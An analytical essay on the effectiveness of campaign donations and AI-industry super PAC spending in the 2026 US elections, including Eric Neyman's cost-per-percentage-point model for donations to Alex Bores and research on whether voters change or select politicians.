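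They suggested that people mostly give to campaigns for the same reasons they give to charity. About 21 million Americans contributed in the 2000 election, giving roughly $115 on average. Few could have expected a favour for that sum, and many gave because they cared about the cause or because a friend asked them. In Olson's terms, the friend's request was a selective incentive.

Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch found in *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020) that companies do not, on average, profit from backing winning candidates, though donations may have distorted policy in particular cases. Even a case that looks obvious can be hard to judge. When President Trump made a decision that energy companies wanted, observers pointed to their donations. Spenkuch told Kellogg Insight, in *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?*, that nobody knows what would have happened without the money,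 since Trump had supported the industry from the start of his candidacy.

*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey, 2013) found the opposite. It compared companies that had donated to the winners of close special elections, which fill seats vacated mid-term, with companies that had donated to the losers. The gap in their share returns afterwards amounted to 1.7 to 6.8 per cent of a company's value. For a company worth $10 billion, even the lower figure is $170 million, in return for a contribution that the law limits to thousands of dollars. That would make Tullock's puzzle even harder to explain.

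*Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* reports no noticeable change in the share prices of affected companies after major rulings on political money. These rulings affected hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving, so share prices should have moved if that giving had been earning enormous returns. Overall, the evidence suggests that an ordinary company donation earns little, though Akey's result is a reason for some doubt.

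AI could be an exception. Most of these studies of Congress looked at floor votes, but a donor might have more success earlier, when a committee decides what to leave out of a bill. Ansolabehere and colleagues accept that a market for favours may exist in some niches. A technical clause about who audits AI models could be one, since few voters will have heard of it and many legislators will have no settled view. The data in their paper also predate the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which let outside groups spend unlimited sums, so we can learn little from them about a super PAC with tens of millions of dollars.

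### Endorsements and fear

Early donations may help a candidate beyond the advertisements they pay for. A union that endorses a hopeless candidate wastes its endorsement and may offend the winner, so it looks for signs that a candidate can win. Fundraising is one of the easiest signs to read, because campaigns often announce their first-day total and must publish totals every quarter. A large total may attract endorsements and discourage rivals from entering the race. Supporters face something like the assurance problem of the engineer and the open letter. The reasoning is plausible and political operatives seem to believe it, but none of the experiments above tested it.

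Fear is harder still to measure, because money can influence a legislator without being spent. Suppose a legislator drops an AI bill because she expects a super PAC to attack her. The super PAC then has no reason to attack, and its accounts contain no record of its influence. In their 2016 article, Kalla and Broockman compared scholars who count only the money spent to police who conclude that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them.

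Donors can also give out of fear. In some of the economic models that Ansolabehere and colleagues describe, a legislator in a powerful position threatens an industry with regulation or hostile hearings unless it contributes. Committee chairs do raise substantially more than other members. An AI company that donates to a chair may want a favour or just to be left alone, and the donation records don't show which.

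### The price of a percentage point

In October 2025 Eric Neyman, who writes about political giving for people worried about AI, estimated how much donations would help the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI law. The district was safely Democratic, so Neyman modelled only the primary, which Bores later lost.

He expected about 90,000 people to vote. He guessed that Micah Lasher would get 35 per cent of the vote, Bores 25, Erik Bottcher 15 and everyone else 25, with a great deal of uncertainty around each share. In his simulations, Bores lost by less than one percentage point 1.45 per cent of the time. One thousand votes is slightly more than one per cent of 90,000, so the chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes was about 1.6 per cent.

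Neyman then assumed that a campaign must spend $300 to gain one vote. An extra $300,000 would bring in 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 per point.

The whole calculation is the cost of a vote divided by the chance that a vote is decisive. If a vote costs *c*, and one more vote has a chance *p* of changing the result, then

cost of one percentage point = 0.01 × *c* / *p*

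Dividing a 1.6 per cent chance by 1,000 votes gives a *p* of about 1 in 62,000, close to the 1 in 54,000 of the invented primary in the discussion of voting. Multiplying $300 by 62,000 gives nearly $19 million, and a hundredth of that is the $190,000. The formula works only for small changes, because each extra advertisement persuades fewer people than the last, so $19 million could not guarantee a victory.

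Neyman then made two adjustments. From conversations with political operatives, he guessed that endorsements and the other benefits of early strength made a dollar given before the end of 2025 worth twice as much as a later one. He used a factor of 2.5 for money given on 20 October, the day Bores announced his campaign. (His appendix at one point starts this step from $210,000, but only $190,000 gives the results he reports.)

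He also expected the light-regulation network to spend more against Bores as Bores raised more. He put an 80 per cent chance on about $300,000 of additional spending and a 5 per cent chance on about $2 million. He thought each of those dollars would have only about a quarter of the effect of a dollar donated early, because outside spending wins few endorsements and the network could not coordinate with a candidate. For this and a few smaller reasons, he lowered his estimate of the value of a donation to Bores by 10 per cent.

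| Cost of raising Bores's chance by one point | Given later in 2025 | Given on launch day |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the votes that money buys | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| After the multiplier for early money | $95,000 | $75,000 |
| After the discount for provoked opposition | $105,000 | $85,000 |

At the launch-day price, a $3,500 donation had about a 1 in 2,400 chance of changing who won, roughly the effect of 25 votes. A supporter of lighter AI rules who wanted to stop Bores could have used the same formula to estimate the effect of a donation to his strongest rival.

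Michael Dickens rebuilt the model and replaced most of the single numbers with ranges. He thought the structure very reasonable, and his middle estimates were close to Neyman's. But his range was wide: he thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a point cost between $36,000 and $380,000. Neyman's own interval for launch-day gifts was narrower, at roughly $40,000 to $170,000. If a point cost $36,000, a $3,500 gift would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the result. If it cost $380,000, the chance would be about 1 in 11,000.

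Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about the cost of a vote. Neyman said he had no good source for that cost. He started with the $100 that experts mention casually and tripled it, mainly because advertising in New York is expensive. Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for studies and found the figure reasonable, but the top of his middle range was ten times the bottom. He thought the best way to improve the model would be another five to ten hours of research on the cost of a vote.

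The multiplier for early money and the discount for provoked opposition, which Dickens called "completely made up", came next in importance. He suspected that 10 per cent was too low for the discount, but had no evidence for a better number. Turnout mattered less. About 90,000 people had voted in each of the district's primaries since 2020, but only 45,000 in 2018, and he could not explain the jump. If turnout had fallen back to the 2018 level, each vote would have been about twice as likely to decide the race.

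The two men's agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Dickens kept most of Neyman's guesses. The result of the primary can't settle whether they are right either, since Neyman gave Bores only a 20 per cent chance and so expected him to lose. Neyman's model is most useful for comparing candidates, because an error in the estimated cost of a vote would affect similar primaries in much the same way. It also gives a rough size for a typical gift's effect, somewhere between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand, which suggests that $3,500 has a small effect but not zero.

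### Who can give, and what it costs them

Only US citizens and permanent residents may donate to a federal candidate. In the 2026 elections each could give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Neyman at first recommended giving both, even though Bores would need to campaign hard only in the primary. The full $7,000 counted towards the fundraising totals that impress endorsers, and a campaign that loses its primary returns the general-election half. Neyman's odds implied an 80 per cent chance that donors would get that half back, after it had already provided most of its benefit. He cut his recommendation to $3,500 in April 2026, after the last quarterly reporting deadline before the primary.

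Donations are also public, which may hurt some donors' job prospects later. Neyman believed that the Trump administration was screening applicants for some federal jobs by loyalty, and guessed that it held donations to Democrats against them. Some people think this fear is exaggerated, because JD Vance once called Trump "America's Hitler" and still became his vice-president. But Vance was a senator with a following by then, and a junior applicant has much less to offer the administration in exchange for overlooking a donation. Nobody has published figures on how often people lose out on jobs because of their donations.

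Neyman concluded that donating was probably worthwhile for most technical AI safety researchers and a close call for people who work on AI policy, who are more likely to want a government job. He advised AI safety researchers who had no recent donations to Democrats on record not to make small gifts of around $250. Such a gift buys little but still appears in the public record. Perversely, the people who know most about a candidate's AI record often have the strongest reason not to donate to him.

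Opponents can search the same records for material to use against the candidate. Neyman expected hostile coverage of Bores's links to AI safety donors. Voters in Manhattan might reasonably ask why so many people elsewhere wanted to help choose their representative.

### How the cap creates a collective-action problem

Without a limit on donations, one rich supporter could have bought the whole percentage point by giving $85,000 on launch day, which would have made the supporters what Olson calls a privileged group. With donations capped at $3,500 per person per election, raising that sum takes 25 people. Raising $1 million takes 286 people, or 143 if each also gives the maximum for the general election.

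Each of the 25 has the usual reason to free-ride. If the other 24 give and she does not, Bores's chance still rises by 0.96 of a percentage point, and she keeps her $3,500. If none of them give, her money adds only 0.04 of a point.

Endorsements change a donor's calculation somewhat. If a campaign must raise a certain total before unions and reporters take it seriously, her gift is worth more when she expects it to help the campaign reach that total. A campaign can build that expectation by asking everyone to give on the same day, as Neyman did, although he apologised for rushing people's decisions. It also helps if the donors already know one another, as many people in AI safety do. Bores's supporters could use a donation link that showed the campaign they were giving because of AI.

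The cap does not apply to super PACs, but their money is weaker evidence that a candidate has broad support. Neyman guesses that a dollar spent by a super PAC is worth a quarter as much as a dollar donated early to the candidate. If so, a super PAC has to spend about $14,000 to match one early donation of $3,500.

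## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

Technology fortunes had funded super PACs before AI companies did, with very different results. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher on AI policy and pandemic prevention, ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. He and Sam Bankman-Fried, then the billionaire head of the crypto exchange FTX, both had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Bankman-Fried's super PAC spent more than $10 million to help Flynn. Rival candidates made the money an issue, and a state legislator, Andrea Salinas, beat him by about 37 per cent to 18. Flynn got roughly 13,000 votes, so the super PAC spent more than $750 for each one. The scandal over FTX's collapse can't explain the loss, because FTX collapsed that November, after the primary.

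Two years later the crypto industry seemed to do much better. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who wanted tighter rules on crypto. He lost, and Fairshake claimed credit almost at once, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* by Molly White (2026), who runs a tracker of technology money in elections and is a critic of such spending. Fortune (2024) noted that the industry's advertisements in battleground races never mentioned crypto. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund to punish candidates who want unwelcome rules and reward allies in both parties.

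### The two networks

Leading the Future, the centre of the network that wants light regulation and preemption of state AI laws, adopted Fairshake's method. It launched in August 2025 with around $100 million in backing. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The network includes the super PACs Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans.

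Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started the pro-regulation network a few months later to oppose the earlier one. Much of the newer network's money comes from the AI company Anthropic and its staff. It too has a super PAC for each party, plus a bipartisan one, all tied to a 501(c)(4) organisation called Public First Action.

This structure makes the network look poorer than it is. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Leading the Future held $31.5 million at the end of June, while the three pro-regulation super PACs together held about $2.1 million. But Public First Action, which does not file the same reports, gave nearly $10 million to the Democratic super PAC in the second quarter alone. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports that the organisation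 says its total fundraising is more than $80 million.

The two networks' policies are closer than their feud suggests. According to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website, both support some safeguards, including protections for children online. They disagree most about preemption, but even there their positions partly overlap.

The groups chose races differently. Leading the Future spread its money widely and looked for safe seats with contested primaries. Fox News reported that the group would spend $1.5 million on three Republicans in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, all in reliably Republican districts. Leading the Future's advertisements often resembled Fairshake's. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that called congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 running the ad, and Gober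 won the nomination.

The pro-regulation network backed fewer candidates and spent more on each. Several had written state AI laws, including Alex Bores in New York, Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California.

### What they spent and who won

NDTV Profit reports that the pro-regulation network spent more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and that the light-regulation network spent at least $54 million, for a total of at least $117 million. But White's tracker, which Stan cites, shows only $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

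The larger totals probably include state races, general issue advertising and running costs. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on Florida's governor's race. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* puts Leading the Future's spending on primaries at $27.4 million, and Stan puts its general-election spending at about $10 million, for a total of roughly $37 million, well short of $54 million. The filings are also an imperfect check. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules.

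| Candidates for Congress | Pro-regulation network | Light-regulation network |
|---|---|---|
| Backed | 17 | 48 |
| Won | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |
| Uncalled in early November | none reported | 2 |
| Largest sum on one race | about $15 million for Bores, who lost | $8 million against Bores, who lost |

One of the two uncalled races was for the Senate in Mississippi, where the light-regulation network backed Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith. Democrats have since taken that seat, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated as Numbers Guru Exposes Huge Election Money Pit*. The network's final count is therefore at most 42 of 48.

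The light-regulation network had a much higher win rate, but a win rate mostly reflects how a committee picks its candidates. A super PAC could give $10,000 to each of 40 candidates who are certain to win, then spend $5 million on each of eight close races and lose them all. Its win rate would be 83 per cent, although 99 per cent of its money went to losing candidates and it changed no results.

Fairshake's record in 2026 was a milder version of this. A spokesman gave a crypto newsletter figures that came to a 92 per cent success rate. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future also backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI.

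Counting dollars instead of candidates is also biased, because committees often spend most when their candidate is at risk of losing. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White 2026) reports that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, and that those nine races account for $74.7 million of the money. But $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, so the total is very weak evidence about AI money.

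What the money achieved depends on how many results it changed, which a tally of winners doesn't show. The race it most likely changed was the primary of Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. The pro-regulation network spent $1.6 million to help her survive a challenge from the left. Shortly after the vote, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that she led by little more than 1,000 votes, and she went on to win.

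Neyman's guesses about Bores, $300 per vote and a discount for super PAC money, together imply $600 of super PAC money per vote. At that rate, $1.6 million would have brought Foushee about 2,700 votes, more than her lead. If this is roughly right, the network saved her seat, but Neyman was guessing the price of a vote in Manhattan, not North Carolina.

### New York's 12th district

The two networks fought each other hardest over an open House seat in Manhattan. Bores, a state assembly member running for the seat, had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety standards for developers of advanced AI. In November 2025, a month before the governor signed the act, Leading the Future named him as its first target. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that he was then far from leading a crowded field.

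Attacking an outsider makes sense if the intended audience is other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that Leading the Future wanted politicians to know it would go after anyone who pushed AI rules without the industry's input. He said the pro-regulation network wanted them to know it would support such people.

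Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against Bores. Reported spending for him ranges from $15 million to $19 million, mainly because reports count different groups. The $15 million figure covers only the pro-regulation network, while Arizona Capitol Times (2026) attributes nearly $19 million to three AI-focused PACs combined. Sledge's analysis of filings puts the two rival networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which would leave only about $13 million from the pro-regulation side.

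On any of these counts, AI groups spent much more to elect Bores than to stop him. But his main rival, Micah Lasher, also had $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Including that money, outside groups and donors spent about $18 million to beat Bores and $13 million to $19 million to elect him.

Lasher won on 23 June by 39.1 per cent to 35.0, with most votes counted. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* notes that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers. So for anyone voting on AI alone, the difference between the candidates (the *B* in Riker and Ordeshook's formula) was small. Leading the Future had not replaced a supporter of AI rules with an opponent, though a law's author may know more and fight harder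 than a co-sponsor.

The network did not celebrate Bores's loss. Josh Vlasto, one of its founders, said it would keep backing candidates who want a national framework. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which campaigns for stricter rules, took this response as a sign that the network knew it hadn't caused the loss. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attack and that the backlash carried him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to the issue. Kovacevich thought both sides had failed, since the pro-regulation network had wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

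Calvin may be right that the attack helped Bores, but the polls he cites don't prove it. Unknown candidates often rise in the polls as voters learn their names, and supporters spent at least $13 million promoting Bores. If the network had stayed out of the race, Bores would not have had the publicity of being its first target, but he might also have avoided $8 million of hostile advertising, and nobody can say which effect was larger.

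### The race and the donation model

In Neyman's model, Leading the Future added at most about $2 million in response to Bores's fundraising. The network eventually spent $8.1 million in all. It would have spent some of that however much Bores raised, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap gives some support to Dickens's suspicion that Neyman's discount for provoked opposition was too small.

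The pro-regulation network's millions also reduced the effect of a $3,500 donation, because extra money counts for less once voters have seen $20 million or $30 million of advertising. But early donations may have helped persuade the network that Bores was worth backing, in which case each had a far greater effect than winning 25 votes.

Bores's loss is a weak test of Neyman's forecast, which gave him a 20 per cent chance of winning. If another forecaster had given Bores a 40 per cent chance, Neyman would have put the probability of a loss at 80 per cent and the other forecaster at 60. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favour Neyman by 57 to 43. It would take eight such losses in eight similar races to favour Neyman by ten to one.

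Donors were paying for a small chance that the result would be very close, so the margin doesn't show that they wasted their money either.

### Why both sides keep spending

The economist Gordon Tullock, who asked why there is so little money in politics, later proposed a simple model of contests like this one. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one side spends *x* and the other spends *y*, the first side's chance is

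*x* / (*x* + *y*)

Suppose a House seat is worth $40 million to each of two networks, and each can spend nothing or $10 million. If neither spends, their chances are equal. The table shows what one network can expect to gain after subtracting what it spent.

| | The other side spends nothing | The other side spends $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| It spends nothing | $20 million | $0 |
| It spends $10 million | $30 million | $10 million |

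The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Spending leaves the network $10 million better off whatever the other side does, and the other side has the same incentive, so both spend. Their chances are still equal, as they would have been if neither had spent, but each side is $10 million poorer, and the money has gone to television stations and consultants.

Each network would also choose to spend $10 million if it could spend any amount. An extra dollar from the first side raises its chance of winning by *y* / (*x* + *y*)², and is worth spending as long as that increase, multiplied by the value of the seat, exceeds a dollar. When both sides value the seat equally, each stops at a quarter of that value. If one network stayed at $10 million, the other would expect a net gain of $10 million from spending the same amount, compared with $8.3 million from spending $5 million and $9 million from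 spending $15 million.

In this kind of model, the two networks' spending achieves nothing compared with a truce. But if only one network withdrew, its chance in the example would fall from 50 per cent to zero, so a donor to either side can reasonably think that her money matters even though it mostly cancels someone else's. A truce would save both networks a lot of money, but each would be tempted to break it, and neither could stop a new super PAC from entering the race. Legal limits on campaign spending are one solution, but since *Citizens United* the United States cannot impose them on super PACs.

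When the sides care unequally, the model predicts that they spend in proportion to what they have at stake. If that held here, the pro-regulation network's $15 million against the other network's $8 million would mean that it cared almost twice as much about this seat. But the model assumes that the candidates are interchangeable, while forecasters expected Lasher to win, and Bloomberg's money strengthened him further. Each network also hoped to influence what other politicians would do, so this seat was not all it had at stake.

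### Did the money frighten legislators?

The argument that AI money made legislators more cautious begins with Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said in 2024 that opposing crypto was a good way to end a career. The following year, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, with votes from 18 Senate Democrats. Some of them may simply have liked the bill, but they had also seen Senator Sherrod Brown lose his seat after Fairshake spent heavily against him, which gave them an obvious reason to be careful about opposing the industry.

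Leading the Future's critics believe it hoped for the same caution about AI. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quotes Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, as saying that the network tried to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety". The network wouldn't need to frighten many lawmakers. NDTV Profit observes that stopping a federal bill is much easier than passing one. AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out, so a bill can fail if 41 senators hold back, for whatever reason.

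Several politicians were not deterred by AI money. Rutinel and Wiener won seats in Congress. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop his AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won his June race. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than AI money. But these politicians are a biased sample, because those whom the money did frighten would not have campaigned on AI.

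Carson said his network's purpose was to make sure that "no elected official will stand alone" when they support AI safeguards. On that view, the $15 million spent in support of Bores was partly a way to reassure other politicians. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar law can see that Leading the Future might attack her and that someone would pay for her defence, but also that Bores lost despite the money spent on his behalf.

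### Did it backfire?

Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argued the day before the New York primary that the attack had increased support for Bores and that the crypto industry's method doesn't work for AI. Most voters had no strong views on crypto, so they didn't mind learning that the industry had paid for an advertisement. Many more voters dislike AI, so a candidate can raise money and win sympathy by naming the AI companies that oppose him.

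There is better evidence of a backlash among donors and activists than among voters. Around the time of the primary, Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to anger at Leading the Future's spending. They had an interest in saying so, but the timing fits. Leading the Future also lost support from its own donors. Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among them, distanced himself from it in October, and Brockman had already cancelled a further gift. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to a press report on Encode AI's website, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the network was unlikely to run such a campaign against another candidate.

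This kind of counter-mobilisation had already happened in the other direction. Kovacevich believes the technology investors created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's growing involvement in state AI laws. So each side can truthfully tell its donors that it is only responding to the other.

Crypto's experience suggests that attacking candidates can also alienate an industry's allies. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, a Democrat whom the industry supported with about $10 million in 2024, criticised its decision to oppose Brown again. IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'* reports that crypto executives are now trying to repair relations with the Democrats, who will control both chambers of Congress.

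California is the best counterexample. The Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026) found that technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on state races there, and that at least nine business-backed Democrats won seats in the legislature. In one district, interest groups, mostly Airbnb, Meta, Google and a crypto billionaire, spent $9.2 million to promote Mark Pulido and attack Ada Briceño, a labour leader who had been ahead in her own polls. She blames the money for her defeat in the primary. Opponents tried to make the spending an issue in these races, but voters were not moved. But most of the groups avoided mentioning AI and had many other interests in California, so their success does not show that voters would accept a campaign against AI rules.

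### The retreat and the Democratic landslide

After the New York primary, both networks largely stayed out of close races between Democrats and Republicans. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

Sledge's sources thought the companies had finally understood how unpopular they were. According to UA.News, Leading the Future said that primaries offered better value because money there could make a candidate known and influence his approach to AI. Both explanations could be true. The experiments on persuasion support Leading the Future's explanation, but it is also a convenient one for an organisation that voters dislike.

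It made one large exception. In the last weeks of the campaign, Building the Future, a super PAC with close links to the network, joined American Mission in trying to save the seat of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. White counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money for Graham, and Stan counts $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier.

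Miller and colleagues quote Carson's conclusion that the senator's defeat shows "being pro-data center can't help you", but the defeat is weak evidence for this because Republicans lost almost everywhere. Democrats also took Senate seats from them in Mississippi, Texas, Ohio, Iowa and Kansas. *From Dynamism To Diatribe* (Matthews, 2026), a conservative commentator's account of the defeat, notes that news coverage linked voters' anger to high prices, the war in Iran and corruption. The Daily Beast cites an analyst's estimate that Republicans raised about twice as much money as Democrats. Given the size of the swing to Democrats, $4.8 million was never likely to save a senator, and its failure is little guide to what the same money could do in an ordinary year.

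Ohio shows how much the political climate in a given year matters. The crypto industry spent about $40 million against Brown in 2024, when Trump won the state easily, and Brown lost. He won in 2026 even though the industry spent $64 million against him. Fairshake probably deserved less credit for his defeat than it claimed, and its money probably did not cause his return.

The landslide also hurt Republicans whom the pro-regulation network had helped. The network spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary to promote Rhett Marques, who then lost to a Democrat in a district that the state had redrawn to favour Republicans. The network also spent about $600,000 against a Republican incumbent in Colorado, and Rutinel beat him. Party explains all three results more simply than attitudes to AI do. If those attitudes had decided these contests, Marques should have had an advantage that Graham lacked.

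Primaries are better for judging the effect of AI money, since a national swing can't favour either candidate. The evidence is mixed. Gober won in Texas and Foushee in North Carolina, Bores lost in New York, and Fortune (2026) found that AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" in Illinois. A handful of close primaries is too few to estimate an average effect, particularly when the networks chose which races to enter and spent against each other in the most expensive one.

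## Will the politicians you support do what you want?

Helping a candidate win is only useful if she then does something her supporters wanted. Once she takes office, they can't take back their votes or donations, and no court will enforce a campaign promise. They can refuse to support her in the next election, but that may be years away, and the threat means little if she plans to retire.

Donors and the politicians they support have what economists call a principal-agent problem. One person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for her, but can't fully observe or control what the agent does. A homeowner has this problem with a builder, but she can hold back the last payment until the work is done properly. A donor gives money before the politician acts, and an explicit deal to trade money for a vote in Congress would be bribery. A legislator also has many principals, because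 party leaders, unions, local employers and rival AI groups may all have helped elect her, and she can't please them all.

Supporters also struggle to see much of what she does. Her vote on a final bill is public, but they may never learn whether she fought for an audit requirement in a private negotiation. Finding out takes time, and if one supporter holds her to her promises, everyone who wants the same policy gains. Monitoring a politician is therefore a public good, and some supporters will free-ride on the efforts of others.

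A supporter can reduce the problem through selection, by backing a politician who already agrees with her and would act the same way if nobody were watching. She can also use incentives, such as the hope of a donation or the fear of losing an election, to give a politician who doesn't agree a reason to act as if he did.

### Choosing politicians or changing them

Anthony Downs argued that two candidates who compete for the same voters should both move towards the middle. In 1988 the economist Alberto Alesina pointed out that this works only if voters can believe what candidates promise. A candidate with strong views can promise moderation, win, and then do what she wanted anyway. She may keep her promise to protect her reputation for later elections, but only if voters expect her to compromise and would punish her if she didn't.

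Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, tested which account fits the US House of Representatives. They used elections so close that luck largely decided the winner. Suppose the Democrat barely wins one district in 1992 and barely loses a similar one. In 1994 the Democrats have an incumbent's advantage in the first district but not in the second. If fear of losing changes politicians' positions, a Democrat in the first district can be more liberal with less risk of losing, and a Republican there has to move left to compete. If politicians simply follow their own views, the representatives elected in 1994 should differ between the two districts only because the first is more likely to elect a Democrat.

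The researchers measured voting records with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, gives to members of Congress. They had 915 cases between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat received between 48 and 52 per cent of the vote. A narrow win made a party 48 percentage points more likely to win the district's next election, and Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans from comparable districts. Multiplying the two gives the gap that the change of party alone would produce between the later scores of members from districts Democrats had narrowly won and those they had narrowly lost, which is about 22.8 points. The actual gap was 21.2 points, so the change of party could account for all of it, with none left to attribute to fear of voters.

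Lee and colleagues concluded that voters choose between politicians' positions but do not change them. They got the same result with other measures of voting records. In *A Replication of “Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?”*, Button (2018) repeated the analysis with newer methods and elections up to 2012, and his results matched theirs.

This is a strong argument for selection, and for paying attention to primaries, where voters decide which positions they can choose between in November. It may apply less well to AI. The scores summarise votes on many issues, and the parties had settled positions on most of them. A congressman who has opposed tax rises for 20 years is less free to change his position than one who has only recently heard of AI audits. Incentives may therefore work better on AI than on tax, especially before a legislator has taken a side in public.

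### How often parties keep their promises

Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016) found in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges* that parties keep their promises more often than most people expect. They checked 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries, counting only those specific enough to test, which excluded promises such as "fair treatment for all". In 31 of the 33 countries in one international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises.

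Parties that took office kept 59 per cent of their pledges at least in part. The figure for British governing parties was 86 per cent. US presidents' parties did worse than parties that govern alone in parliamentary systems, because a president usually has to bargain with a Congress he does not control.

Some of these promises were easy to keep. About 9 per cent were promises to leave something as it was, and parties kept 89 per cent of those. Without them, the overall rate falls to 56 per cent. In Germany, 45 per cent of opposition parties' pledges came true at least partly, so some of what governing parties promise would probably have happened whoever governed.

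A single member of Congress controls much less than a government does, so she can keep a promise to vote for an AI law but can't ensure that it passes. Thomson and colleagues cite the political scientist Tracy Sulkin, who found that the issues congressional candidates emphasise in their campaigns correlate with their later work as legislators. This is encouraging for anyone backing a candidate who talks a lot about AI. The correlation may be another effect of selection, since candidates probably campaign on what they already care about.

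### What a win is worth

The value of backing a candidate is the product of three numbers:

value = Δ*p* × *I* × *D*

Δ*p* is the increase in the candidate's chance of winning. *I* is the office's influence on the outcome her supporters care about, and *D* is the difference between how she and her rival would use that influence. If any of the three is zero, the support achieves nothing through the office. For example, a donor could double a candidate's chances and still waste the money if the rival would have done the same things.

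Neyman's price of $85,000 per percentage point covers only Δ*p*. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025), he also multiplied four guesses to estimate that electing Bores would lower existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) by about 1 in 5,000.

| Neyman's guess | Running result |
|---|---|
| Wise rather than unwise US government decisions on AI would lower the risk by 5 percentage points | 1 in 20 |
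| Congress accounts for 10 per cent of the government's effect | 1 in 200 |
| Bores would make Congress 2 per cent better on AI | 1 in 10,000 |
| His influence outside Congress, for example in a later cabinet post, would double the total | 1 in 5,000 |

Neyman gave a figure of 2 per cent, which may seem high for one member out of 535, because Bores might be the only one to put AI safety first. Such a member could perhaps get $1 billion for safety research into a budget of $7 trillion, improve the safety clauses in a broader AI bill, or have a major law ready if the political mood changed.

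A $3,500 donation on launch day had about a 1 in 2,400 chance of changing who won, so on these numbers it lowered existential risk by 1 in 12 million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save about 670 lives on average. But nobody has data for any of the four guesses, and errors in them multiply. If each guess is twice as high as it should be, the result is 16 times too high, and the donation would save about 42 lives. Neyman acknowledged that the answer depended on his own views about AI and invited readers to substitute their own numbers. A reader who thinks AI poses no existential risk would get an estimate of zero, and one who expects strict rules to let China take the lead in AI might consider Bores's influence harmful.

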